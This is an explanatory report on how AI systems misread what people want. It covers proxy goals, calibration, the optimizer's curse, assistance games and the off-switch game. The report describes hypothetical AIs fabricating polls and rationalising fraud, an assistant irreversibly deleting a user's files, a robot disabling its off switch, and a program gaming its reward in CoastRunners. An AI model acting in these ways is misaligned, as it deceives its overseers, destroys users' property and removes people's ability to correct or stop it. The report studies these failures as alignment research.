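# Can an AI that does not know the limits of its understanding cause a catastrophe by misreading what people want?

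## What is a confident misreading?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf has to work out what they want, usually from a short instruction and what it learned in training, and it can get this wrong. A *confident misreading* is a wrong belief about what people want, held with more certainty than the evidence supports. The certainty matters because it leaves the system with no reason to check what people meant or to stop. Confident misreadings are a concern of AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it.

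Suppose an architect whose shared drive is nearly full tells an AI assistant to clear out the old files. The assistant finds a folder that nobody has opened for six years, deletes it and reports how much space it has freed. The folder held the only copy of the drawings for her first building. By "old" she meant drafts and duplicates that were no longer useful. The assistant took "old" to mean "not opened for a long time", which gave the right result for almost every other file on the drive.

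The assistant made two errors, and the drawings were lost only because it made both. It was wrong about what she wanted, and it did not know that it might be wrong. If it had made the same wrong guess with some doubt, it would have asked about the six-year-old folder before touching it, she would have said to keep it, and the drawings would have survived. If it had been just as certain but the folder had held duplicates, nothing bad would have happened, and no one would have found out that its certainty was unfounded.

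In this report, an assistant "believes" one reading of an instruction if its choices, or the probabilities it computes in making them, fit that reading better than another. The argument does not require the assistant to have a mind in any stronger sense.

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, drew much the same distinction. He calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what the person wants. If it buys apples because it thinks the person likes them, when the person really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because only its information about the person was wrong. He adds that an aligned system should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be, and that it can get this decision wrong too, "at the meta level". His example is a system that does not understand when it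 may interrupt. An overconfident system would also fail to ask, but because it is too sure of what the person wants. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that, on this account, the system needs something like a hypothesis about what the person wants. That hypothesis can be false, and the system can hold it too firmly.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes another use of "aligned", in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. By that standard, the loss of the drawings is clearly misalignment. Since the label depends on which definition is used, it is safer to ask how the system interpreted the wish and how sure it was.

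### The same loss from other causes

The architect's drawings could also be lost from the drive for a different reason. The assistant might correctly predict that she wants them and delete them anyway, because training left it with a goal of freeing space. Teaching such an assistant more about the architect would not help her. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, uses the word "misalignment" only for harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. Researchers disagree about whether very capable systems would fail in any other way.

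A system can also exploit the way its success is scored. CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks* retells the standard example, a program rewarded for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program drove in small circles, collecting power-ups and crashing into other boats, and scored higher than any human player without racing as its designers intended. It could have found this way to raise its score without having any view, right or wrong, about what its designers wanted.

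The assistant can also fail through lack of skill. It understands that only drafts and duplicates should be deleted, but gets a folder name wrong in the script it writes to delete them. It can also fail through lack of information. For example, it might delete a file because it wrongly believes a backup exists. Christiano distinguishes failing to recognise that an action has a certain side effect from failing to recognise that the person would mind that side effect. Only the second failure is a misreading of what the person wants.

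Finally, the architect's wish may itself be harmful. Suppose a court has ordered her to keep the drawings as evidence, and she wants them gone. An assistant that understands her perfectly will then do more damage than one that misunderstands her. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this argument about future AI agents with general intelligence (AGI). It argues that AGI aligned with its users still carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk.

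A rough way to separate these cases is to suppose that the assistant had asked the architect, "Do you still want these drawings?", and received an honest answer. That answer would have corrected a confident misreading. The indifferent assistant and the one with the faulty script would have learned nothing new. The score-chaser would have had no use for the answer unless it changed the score, and the architect who wants to destroy evidence would have confirmed the order.

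An outsider often can't tell whether a system misread a person's wish or made some other mistake, because both can produce the same result. The system's own explanation is weak evidence. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) lists as an obstacle that people would not know whether to trust a system's answer about what it is trying to do. According to the AI Incident Database, the investor Nick Davidov alleged in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Cowork had deleted about 15 years of family photos after he asked it to organise his wife's desktop. He later recovered them. A message from the system, which Futurism reproduced, attributed the loss to a script acting on a folder it took to be empty. If that is accurate, the error was about the folder's contents, not about what Davidov wanted.

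Some cases are hard to classify even with full access to the system. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that trades shares. Training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it gets caught at insider trading, so it may come to "honestly" believe that its frauds are legitimate. They classify this as misalignment, because they count a system as knowing anything that one could in principle predict from its internal workings or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. In a narrower and more ordinary sense of "know", the AI sincerely misunderstands its instructions, which looks like a confident misreading.

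In another of their scenarios, an AI plans a city in which every neighbourhood has the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes they would agree "if they knew better", and fabricates polls to get it adopted. The AI may be badly wrong about what people would want on reflection, even though it has read their present wishes correctly. But a system that merely misreads people has no obvious reason to hide what it is doing, so fabricating the polls is evidence against an innocent explanation.

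### Putting numbers on wishes and on confidence

To say how much a misreading costs, and how sure is too sure, takes a few standard terms.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. It can describe a person's preferences or serve as a machine's goal. The architect has never written hers down, but it would rank "drive cleared, drawings kept" slightly above "drive still full" and both far above "drawings gone". An AI system's "objective function" is similar. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a definition of it as a numerical function that measures, and thereby defines, the outcome desired of the system.

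The assistant worked from a *proxy goal*, a stated or learned goal that captures only part of what people want. "Delete whatever nobody has opened for years" is a decent proxy for what the architect meant. Using a proxy is fine, and in practice a system can hardly avoid it, but it becomes a problem when the system treats the proxy as everything the person wants.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a system is well calibrated, the claims it holds with 90% confidence prove true nine times in ten. A system can be well calibrated without knowing much. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Likewise, the assistant in the lost drawings case can learn to doubt its reading without learning more about architects. It only needs to know how often readings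 like this one turn out wrong.

*Overconfidence* is confidence that is systematically higher than accuracy. People are often overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* recounts that the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that only 70 to 85% of the answers their subjects were absolutely sure of were correct. Weather forecasters do much better, and they get regular feedback. An assistant that deletes files may get very little feedback, since a lost drawing can go unnoticed for years.

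The last term is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now faces. CeSIA describes an experiment with a game called CoinRun, in which a program earned its reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program kept running right and ignored coins in plain view. "Get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour during training, so a perfect record there was no evidence for one goal over the other. Confidence learned in training can also be misplaced in a new setting. An assistant may have learned on ordinary office drives that its reading of "old files" is nearly always right, and may then be just as certain in a hospital archive, where somebody has to keep the old records.

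### What a question is worth

Suppose that a question does the architect 10 units of harm, in annoyance and delay, and that acting on a misreading does her 1,000,000. If $p$ is the chance that the assistant's reading is wrong, acting at once does $1{,}000{,}000 \times p$ units of harm on average. Asking does 10, assuming that her answer settles the matter. The two are equal when $p$ is 1 in 100,000, so the assistant should ask if $p$ is higher than that and act if it is lower.

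Now suppose the assistant puts the chance of a misreading at one in a million. It expects to lose 1 unit by acting and 10 by asking, so it acts. If readings of this kind are in fact wrong once in a hundred times, acting loses 10,000 units on average, a thousand times as much as asking. Over a thousand such decisions, the assistant expects to lose 1,000 units in total, but it will misread about ten times and lose about 10 million, whereas it would have lost 10,000 by asking every time.

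A calibrated system with the same knowledge of what "old" means to the architect would ask her. It would put the chance of error at one in a hundred, which gives an expected loss of 10,000, so it would accept the loss of 10 from asking. It would not ask about everything. For a temporary file worth 100 units to her, the same one-in-a-hundred doubt gives an expected loss of only 1, so it would delete the file without asking.

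A gap between one in a million and one in a hundred is realistic by human standards. Alexander (2017), in *Probability and Predictions*, reports that people who gave themselves a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on trivia questions were wrong about 5% of the time, which is a wider gap than the assistant's. This is a second-hand summary, and trivia answers are not instructions, so it shows only that confident people can be wrong by this much. Tiny error rates are also hard to establish statistically. Showing at the usual 95% standard that an error rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 consecutive readings without a mistake, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. An assistant that claims such a rate for an unusual folder on one person's drive almost certainly has no such record.

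The rule comes from standard decision theory, and people roughly follow it. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) builds a model on *expected regret*, which is how much someone stands to lose on average by acting now instead of with full information. (For the assistant set on deleting, that is the 1,000,000 multiplied by $p$.) In one of the paper's experiments, 118 people read scenarios such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated how likely they were to respond in various ways. Some uncertainty, compared with none, raised the rating for asking a clarifying question by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. More uncertainty had no measurable further effect. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet, also made people readier to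 ask, but the estimated effect was only about 4.5 points. This evidence suggests that people ask mainly because they notice there is some doubt, and an overconfident system fails to notice it.

Engineers have built the same comparison into AI assistants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user means, simulates the answers a question might bring, and estimates how much better the assistant could then act. The assistant asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When simulated users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often had no estimated benefit, which is sensible because a misreading that someone can undo does little harm.

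But this comparison is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. An assistant that is nearly certain its reading is right will simulate the architect's answer, find that she almost always agrees, and conclude that there is no point in asking her. If its reading is wrong, it will delete the drawings even though it followed the rule correctly. One of the methods in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) therefore calibrates the system's uncertainty and also weighs acting against finding out more.

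### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means large, irreversible harm to many people. The architect's loss is irreversible, but it affects only one person. A bank's payment system might fail for a day and inconvenience millions, but if the bank can put everything right afterwards, the failure is a costly accident rather than a catastrophe.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a different definition of catastrophe from this report. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects something like 10% of the world's population but leaves eventual recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Mass unemployment that destabilised whole economies could be catastrophic by that definition, but it would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here if people later rebuilt their livelihoods without lasting harm.

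Irreversibility also makes asking worthwhile at a much lower chance of error. If the harm from a misreading rises from a million units to a trillion, while the burden of asking stays at 10, the break-even chance of error falls to one in a hundred billion. No realistic track record could justify that much confidence about what people want. So a calibrated system that recognised the stakes and could ask would almost always do so before a step of that size.

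Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that an AI system causes without knowing it, and they think it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself would be severe. They argue that defences against deliberate attack should also stop many honest errors, and that ordinary safety engineering already keeps severe accidents rare. They make exceptions for research in which an AI develops a dangerous technology without realising the danger, and for military uses, where competition may push people to deploy systems despite the risk. Their category includes harm from missing skill or information as well as from misread wishes, so their conclusion is not specific to confident misreading.

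## How does an over-literal reading of a wish do great harm?

An assistant that deletes any file nobody has opened for years does little damage at first, but if it keeps going, it will eventually delete one that somebody needs. People have long told stories about this kind of mistake, usually involving magic rather than machines. More recently, researchers have worked out how far the damage can go and why a system that searches hard for the best plan tends to overrate the plan it finds.

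### Stories about literal magic

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He didn't exclude food, so his food turned to gold too. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) tell a version in which he starves to death, and they call his wish incomplete. Nobody in their version grants the wish, so nobody misunderstands Midas, and the wish comes true as he worded it.

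In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out. He wants a certain amount, but he never tells the broom when to stop, and he doesn't know the spell that would stop it. The broom has almost drowned him by the time the sorcerer comes home. It carries water without any estimate of how much the boy needs, so the flood doesn't result from a wrong estimate.

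Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), used the broom as a warning about computers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he worried that a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in until it has finished. He therefore wanted anyone who uses such a machine to first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If people can see what the machine is doing and stop it in time, a wrong purpose does much less harm. For that, they need timely information as well as a working off switch. Wiener compared operators without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel what position he is in.

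Wiener's everyday example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The program ignores whether anybody will buy the bottles, and the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

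Wiener also retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener lists this among tales of literal-minded magic, but the talisman seems closer to malicious, since it could have granted the wish in many easier ways.

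The draughts (checkers) programs of Wiener's day failed in a way that was more like a mistake. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a program that learned could beat the person who wrote it, but it was clumsy at finishing off a won game. Most of these programs used one strategy throughout the game, and it suited a crowded board. A fixed rule doesn't include the point at which it stops applying, so the programs kept using the strategy when few pieces were left and moving into position mattered more than attacking.

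Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagined a purer case in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His Outcome Pump is a mindless device that resets time until the outcome its user specified comes about. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He did not specify that she should be alive. If he adds that, he still has not specified that she should be unhurt, or anything else he cares about. The device also has a button for users who regret a result, and it steers towards outcomes in which nobody presses the button. But an unpressed button is also only a proxy for the user having no reason to press it, and in the story a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it.

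The broom, the factory program and the Outcome Pump could not have used the answer to a clarifying question, because none of them has any representation of what the person wants. They therefore cannot confidently misread a wish, which would require a belief about it. But a machine that was certain Midas wanted only gold would behave exactly as the magic does, so the stories are a fair guide to what happens once a system treats an incomplete goal as the whole wish. They give no reason to think that an AI would do this because it misunderstood people. Anyone who understands ordinary speech knows that a man who wants his mother out of a fire wants her alive. It is similarly doubtful that misunderstanding would lead to the outcome in a modern version of these stories, where a machine that is supposed to make people happy puts them on a dopamine drip.

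### Reading too much into a request

An assistant can also read too much into a request. Suppose the architect asks for a tidy drive, and the assistant infers that she is closing her practice and cancels her software licences. A more literal reading would have served her better.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this error in robots that learn what people want by watching them. They call a person *literal* if she simply does what she wants, and *pedagogic* if she acts to show the robot what she wants. The robot has to assume one or the other. In their example, a robot that doesn't know whether walking on the grass is acceptable sees someone keep to the pavement. A literal person who may use the grass picks either route equally often, so a robot that assumes she is literal and began at even odds would now put the chance that the grass is forbidden at two in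 three. A pedagogic person who may use the grass would always walk on it to show that it is allowed, so a robot that assumes she is pedagogic becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if she wasn't trying to teach the robot and just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that, whatever the task, a robot that expects teaching from a literal person never does better than a robot that takes a person who is teaching literally. Their proof starts with a literal person and a robot that takes her literally. If she begins to teach, the result gets no worse, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as behaviour that does at least as well with that robot. If the robot instead begins to expect teaching while she stays literal, the result gets no better, because taking her literally was already the best response.

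They also tested the claim on data from 60 people who moved through small grids of safe and dangerous tiles. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would study their moves. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with the literal players than the literal robot did with the teachers. People didn't teach quite as its model predicted. Even with those who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though that difference was not significant.

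"Literal" has a narrower meaning here than in the story of Midas. The literal robot treats what it sees as only weak evidence of what a person wants and stays unsure, which is why its mistake does less harm. That differs from the magic that killed Midas, which treats one sentence as everything he will ever want.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

When Midas's food turns to gold, he gains gold and loses food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build a general model of this kind of tradeoff. In it, a person wants more of each of $L$ features of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A machine has a proxy goal that counts only $J$ of these features, where $J$ is smaller than $L$, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. They make no assumption about how the machine does this.

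If the machine settles into a final state, every feature that its goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value, even though the goal doesn't call for reducing it. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to get more of something the goal includes, so it would not have settled yet.

Let $x$ be Midas's gold and $y$ his food, with 100 units of resources to divide between them, so that $x + y = 100$. His true utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each doubling of either one is worth the same to him, but the machine's objective includes only $x$.

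| Gold $x$ | Food $y$ | Proxy $\ln x$ | True utility $\ln x + \ln y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |
| 99.999999 | 0.000001 | 4.61 | −9.21 |

While gold is scarce, the machine does Midas good, and anyone who watched it go from 10 units of gold to 50 would conclude that counting gold works. At the even split, turning a sliver of food into gold adds as much to his utility as it takes away. With 99 units of gold and 1 of food, it takes away 99 times as much as it adds, but the machine continues because the proxy still goes up. Between the even split and 99.99 units of gold, the proxy rises only from 3.91 to 4.61, while true utility falls from 7.82 to about 0. After that, each tenfold cut in food lowers his utility by about another 2.3, with no limit to how far it can fall,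 and the extra gold adds almost nothing.

The loss is unlimited only under certain conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either lead to an impossible state or lower utility below any level the person might name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to ensure this in simple cases. Second, some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. If something kept Midas's food from dropping below 1 unit, his utility could never fall below 4.60, however long the machine ran.

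The paper's own example shows how much the harm depends on how low a feature can fall. A company's recommendation system affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. In the paper's simulation, the system does some good at first and then more harm than good, whichever two features the company tells it to count. If no feature could fall below zero, the best arrangement would still set all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that counted only revenue and engagement quality would end with 7.07 of each and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss would stop there, at about 30% of the best total.

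We can't tell from the mathematics whether human welfare has a floor. Food, air and a bearable temperature behave somewhat like $y$ in the table, since losing the last of them does far more harm than losing the first. Death sets a floor of a sort, but one low enough to allow a catastrophe. The theorem also assumes that the machine never stops optimising. An assistant asked to free 50 gigabytes can stop once it has freed them, but a program that maximises a company's revenue has no such stopping point. The machine in the model also treats its goal as final, whereas some designs treat a stated goal as evidence of what the person wants.

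Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two changes that help. The simpler one is to make the machine leave unchanged everything its goal doesn't mention. Suppose 30 of Midas's 100 units are in gold, 40 in food and 30 idle. A machine that must keep food at 40 can move the idle units into gold, which raises his true utility from 7.09 to 7.78, close to the maximum of 7.82. If no units are idle, the machine can't move anything, which is also safe. In practice, it would have to avoid disturbing a large number of things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by limiting how much a machine changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

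Their other change lets the person check the machine regularly and either change its goal or switch it off. These checks alone don't guarantee that the person avoids a loss, because a wasteful machine could destroy most of the food for a speck of gold before the first one. The only policy sure to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off at once. They therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing and gives up food only to make gold. Its goal should then include whatever the person would currently benefit most from having more of.

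Midas starts with 10 units of gold and 90 of food, so more gold helps him until he has 50 of each. If he checks after every 10 units the machine moves from food to gold, he can stop it at exactly 50. If the machine moves 89 units before he looks, he is left with 99 units of gold and 1 of food, and his utility has dropped from 6.80 to 4.60. This is an example of Wiener's point about speed. The method also requires that Midas can see his food running low and that the machine doesn't stop him from changing its goal. The architect would not have met the first of these two requirements, since she might not have noticed for years that her drawings were gone.

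### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Even when a system's estimates leave nothing out and are right on average, it tends to overestimate the value of the plan it picks as best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Each estimate is a little too high or too low by chance, so the plan with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly through luck, much as a student's best mark in ten exams tends to overstate their ability.

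Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the estimates scatter around 0 in a bell curve with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1. Smith and Winkler calculate that the best-looking of three plans then appears to be worth 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of ten 1.54. For 1,000 plans the figure is about 3.2. The average grows slowly because it can't exceed $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $N$ plans, a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses. Even for a million plans, it stays below 5.3.

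*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers plans of different value. The plan the system picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and a true value no higher. So the pick's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best plan's error. The best plan's error averages zero because the estimates are right on average, so the pick's average error can't be negative.

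When all the plans are worth the same, overrating one does harm only if it leads the system to pass up a safer alternative, such as asking. Suppose asking the architect first is worth 1, which the assistant knows exactly, and every plan it could carry out without asking is truly worth 0. If it considers one such plan, chance makes that plan look better than asking about 16% of the time. With ten plans, at least one looks better than asking about 82% of the time, and with 1,000 plans, at least one almost always does. Considering more plans therefore makes the assistant less likely to ask, even though it has learned nothing new about what the architect wants.

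Searching for the highest-rated plan also favours the plans that the system understands least. Suppose that ten plans all have a true value of 0, and that the standard error of the system's estimates is 0.1 for five familiar plans and 2 for five strange ones. A strange plan will get the highest estimate about 96 times in 100. A plan to save someone from a fire with an explosion would be one of the strange ones.

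Real differences between plans weaken the effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They originally put the average overrating at 0.22 for three plans worth −1, 0 and 1. After a reader found an error in their simulation, their *Correction to* the original paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54. The average overrating falls to 0.07 when the plans are worth −3, 0 and 3, because the system then almost always picks the right one. Errors that all the plans share also weaken the effect. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for drilling there looks too good, but the choice between them doesn't change.

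The curse also affects systems that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes the system worse by 1 and a test with a standard error of 1. The change passes about 16% of the time. When it does, the test overstates its value by 1.53 on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about 0.5.

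### When shrinkage cures this and when it does not

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with some scepticism. *Bayesian shrinkage* moves each estimate towards what plans of that kind are usually worth, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. If the true values of such plans form a bell curve with average $m$ and spread $\tau$, and the estimate has standard error $\sigma$, then

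$$\text{revised estimate} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m).$$

When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 and $m$ is 0, the rule halves every estimate. The best-looking of ten plans has an average estimate of 2.18, which the rule cuts to 1.09, the plan's average true value. The correction is exact because the revised figure is the average true value of plans with that estimate, and picking the highest one adds no information. When all the plans are truly worth 0 and the system has that information, $\tau$ is 0, so every estimate shrinks to 0 and no plan looks better than asking.

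If the value estimates for all the plans are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking. The system picks the same plan as before but gives it a lower estimated value, which can be enough to make asking look better. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which plan the system picks, and it tends to favour plans the system understands.

All of this depends on knowing $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, and Ben-Haim asks where those numbers should come from. Suppose the system uses a spread of 3 for the plans when the real spread is 1. It then keeps nine tenths of each estimate instead of half. It values its chosen plan at 1.96 when the plan is worth 1.09, so most of the overrating remains. The architect's assistant might take its numbers from thousands of ordinary office drives, but those numbers would be of little use for judging a folder that holds the only copy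 of something.

Checking the system's accuracy doesn't remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that use a statistical model both to choose a policy and to predict its benefit. Accuracy, stability, calibration and tests on fresh data cannot rule out gains that exist only in the model, even when the data come from a randomised trial. A system can be very accurate on average and still be wrong about the plan it chooses. For example, a system might rate 990 of 1,000 plans correctly and wildly overrate the other 10. It would be right 99% of the time, but because it chooses the plan it rates highest, it would almost always choose one of the 10.

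*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports this happening with simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and a policy that copied demonstrations succeeded in all 10 runs. Bakshi and Bose then added a planner that, at each step, tries 256 variations on the policy's plan and gives more weight to those that a learned scoring model rates highly. The scoring model was trained on 300 pairs of clips in which one of the two authors had marked the better clip without knowing the true scores. Where he expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the planner gave highly rated variations only a little extra weight, but in none of 20 when it favoured them strongly.

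In that task, the planner beat the copied policy by 1,090 points to 898 when it used the true score instead of the learned judge, so search itself was not the problem. Across the experiments, harder search against a learned judge cut true performance by up to 76%, even though the judges matched 75 to 97% of the human or simulated preferences that Bakshi and Bose had held back for testing. More labels helped in only some tasks. With 2,000 simulated labels, harder search became safe in the drawer task, but in a task where the arm slides a plate it still cut the score from 977 to 319. Harder search also hurt the performance of a simulated one-legged robot even with the true score, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed falls that came later.

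They also prove how large the overrating can get when the errors aren't random. If the errors across 1,000 plans have a spread of 1, chance makes the best-looking plan appear about 3.2 too good. With the same spread, the figure can reach $\sqrt{999}$, or about 31.6, if the error falls almost entirely on the plan that the system picks. A literal reading of a wish can come close to this worst case. In a fire, a person's distance from the centre of the building is a good measure of nearly every way they might leave, but it badly overrates being thrown out by an explosion.

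The safest remedy they tested limits how strongly the planner may favour high scores, and the limit is tighter the more the judge errs on the planner's own proposals. They measured that error by using the true score, in place of a person's judgement, to rank 100 pairs of those proposals. In the drawer and plate tasks, the planner then kept 86 to 94% of the copied policy's performance. The rule reduced the gains in tasks where searching would have helped, and it can't detect a mistake that the judge shares with whoever does the ranking.

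## Why would a machine unsure of its goal ask first?

A planner that ranks plans by a fixed score gains nothing by asking a person which plan she prefers, since her answer can't change the score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that most AI research shares this flaw. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes a "standard model" in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. He considers the model a mistake because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly.

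Russell proposes three principles to replace it:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Under these principles, a machine treats a person's instructions as evidence of what she wants, along with her other behaviour, including her choices, her permissions and what she leaves alone. The architect's request to clear out old files would be one piece of evidence, and her keeping her first drawings for six years would be another. The machine also has to allow for human limits. If it assumed people always act in their own best interest, it would conclude that a chess player who blunders wanted to lose.

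An *assistance game* is a formal model of this arrangement. A machine serves a person's utility function, which it does not know and learns from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The robot begins with probabilities for the two shapes, revises them after each of her moves, and succeeds only if she gets the shape she wanted.

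The person can also teach the machine, as Milli and Dragan's pedagogic players did. In an example by Russell (2019), a paperclip is worth 0.49 to a person and a staple 0.51, and the robot has no idea which she prefers. She makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each only 1.00, but making two staples would suggest that she wants only staples. Since 90 staples are worth 45.9 to her and 50 of each are worth 50, she gains overall by giving up 0.02 to show the robot that she wants both.

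### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose utility to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, disabling its off switch so that nobody can stop it. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can *defer* by proposing the action and letting the person allow or forbid it.

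| Robot's move | If the person would allow the action | If the person would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$ to her. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

The first term is the average value of waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or switching off. If $\Delta$ is positive, the robot does best to wait.

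The paper's Theorem 1 assumes the person is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. $\Delta$ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

To see why, consider each possible value of $U$ separately. If the action is good, the person allows it, and waiting gives the same result as acting. If it is bad, she forbids it, and waiting gives the same result as switching off. Waiting therefore does as well as the better of the two alternatives in every case, whereas the robot would otherwise have to pick one of them without knowing $U$. Written out, the incentive is

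$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\}.$$

When acting looks better than switching off, the second quantity, the average harm that the person's veto would prevent, is smaller. This is the expected regret of acting without asking.

The argument works only if the person's answer depends on $U$. Suppose random lightning strikes determined whether the robot was switched off, and let $p$ be the chance that the action went ahead. Waiting would be worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the robot could get by choosing the better of acting at once and switching itself off. A robot with a fixed goal treats a person at the switch much like the lightning, as an obstacle. In Russell's example, a robot that must fetch coffee disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

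Certainty about $U$ also removes the incentive. If the robot is sure that the action has one particular value $U$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -U\,(1-\pi(U)) & \text{if } U \ge 0, \\ U\,\pi(U) & \text{if } U < 0. \end{cases}$$

Neither line can be above 0. A robot that is sure the action is good expects waiting to change the outcome only if the person mistakenly forbids it, and a robot that is sure the action is bad expects waiting to change the outcome only if she mistakenly allows it. By the paper's Corollary 1, a robot that is certain finds waiting optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Even then, the robot gains nothing by waiting. The corollary applies whether or not the robot's certainty is justified.

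### A hotel booking

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's. An AI assistant has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she doesn't, it makes no booking. Asking is therefore worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$ on average, 8 more than booking at once.

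Now suppose the assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90, and is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. The assistant should still ask, as the theorem requires, but it gains only 0.5.

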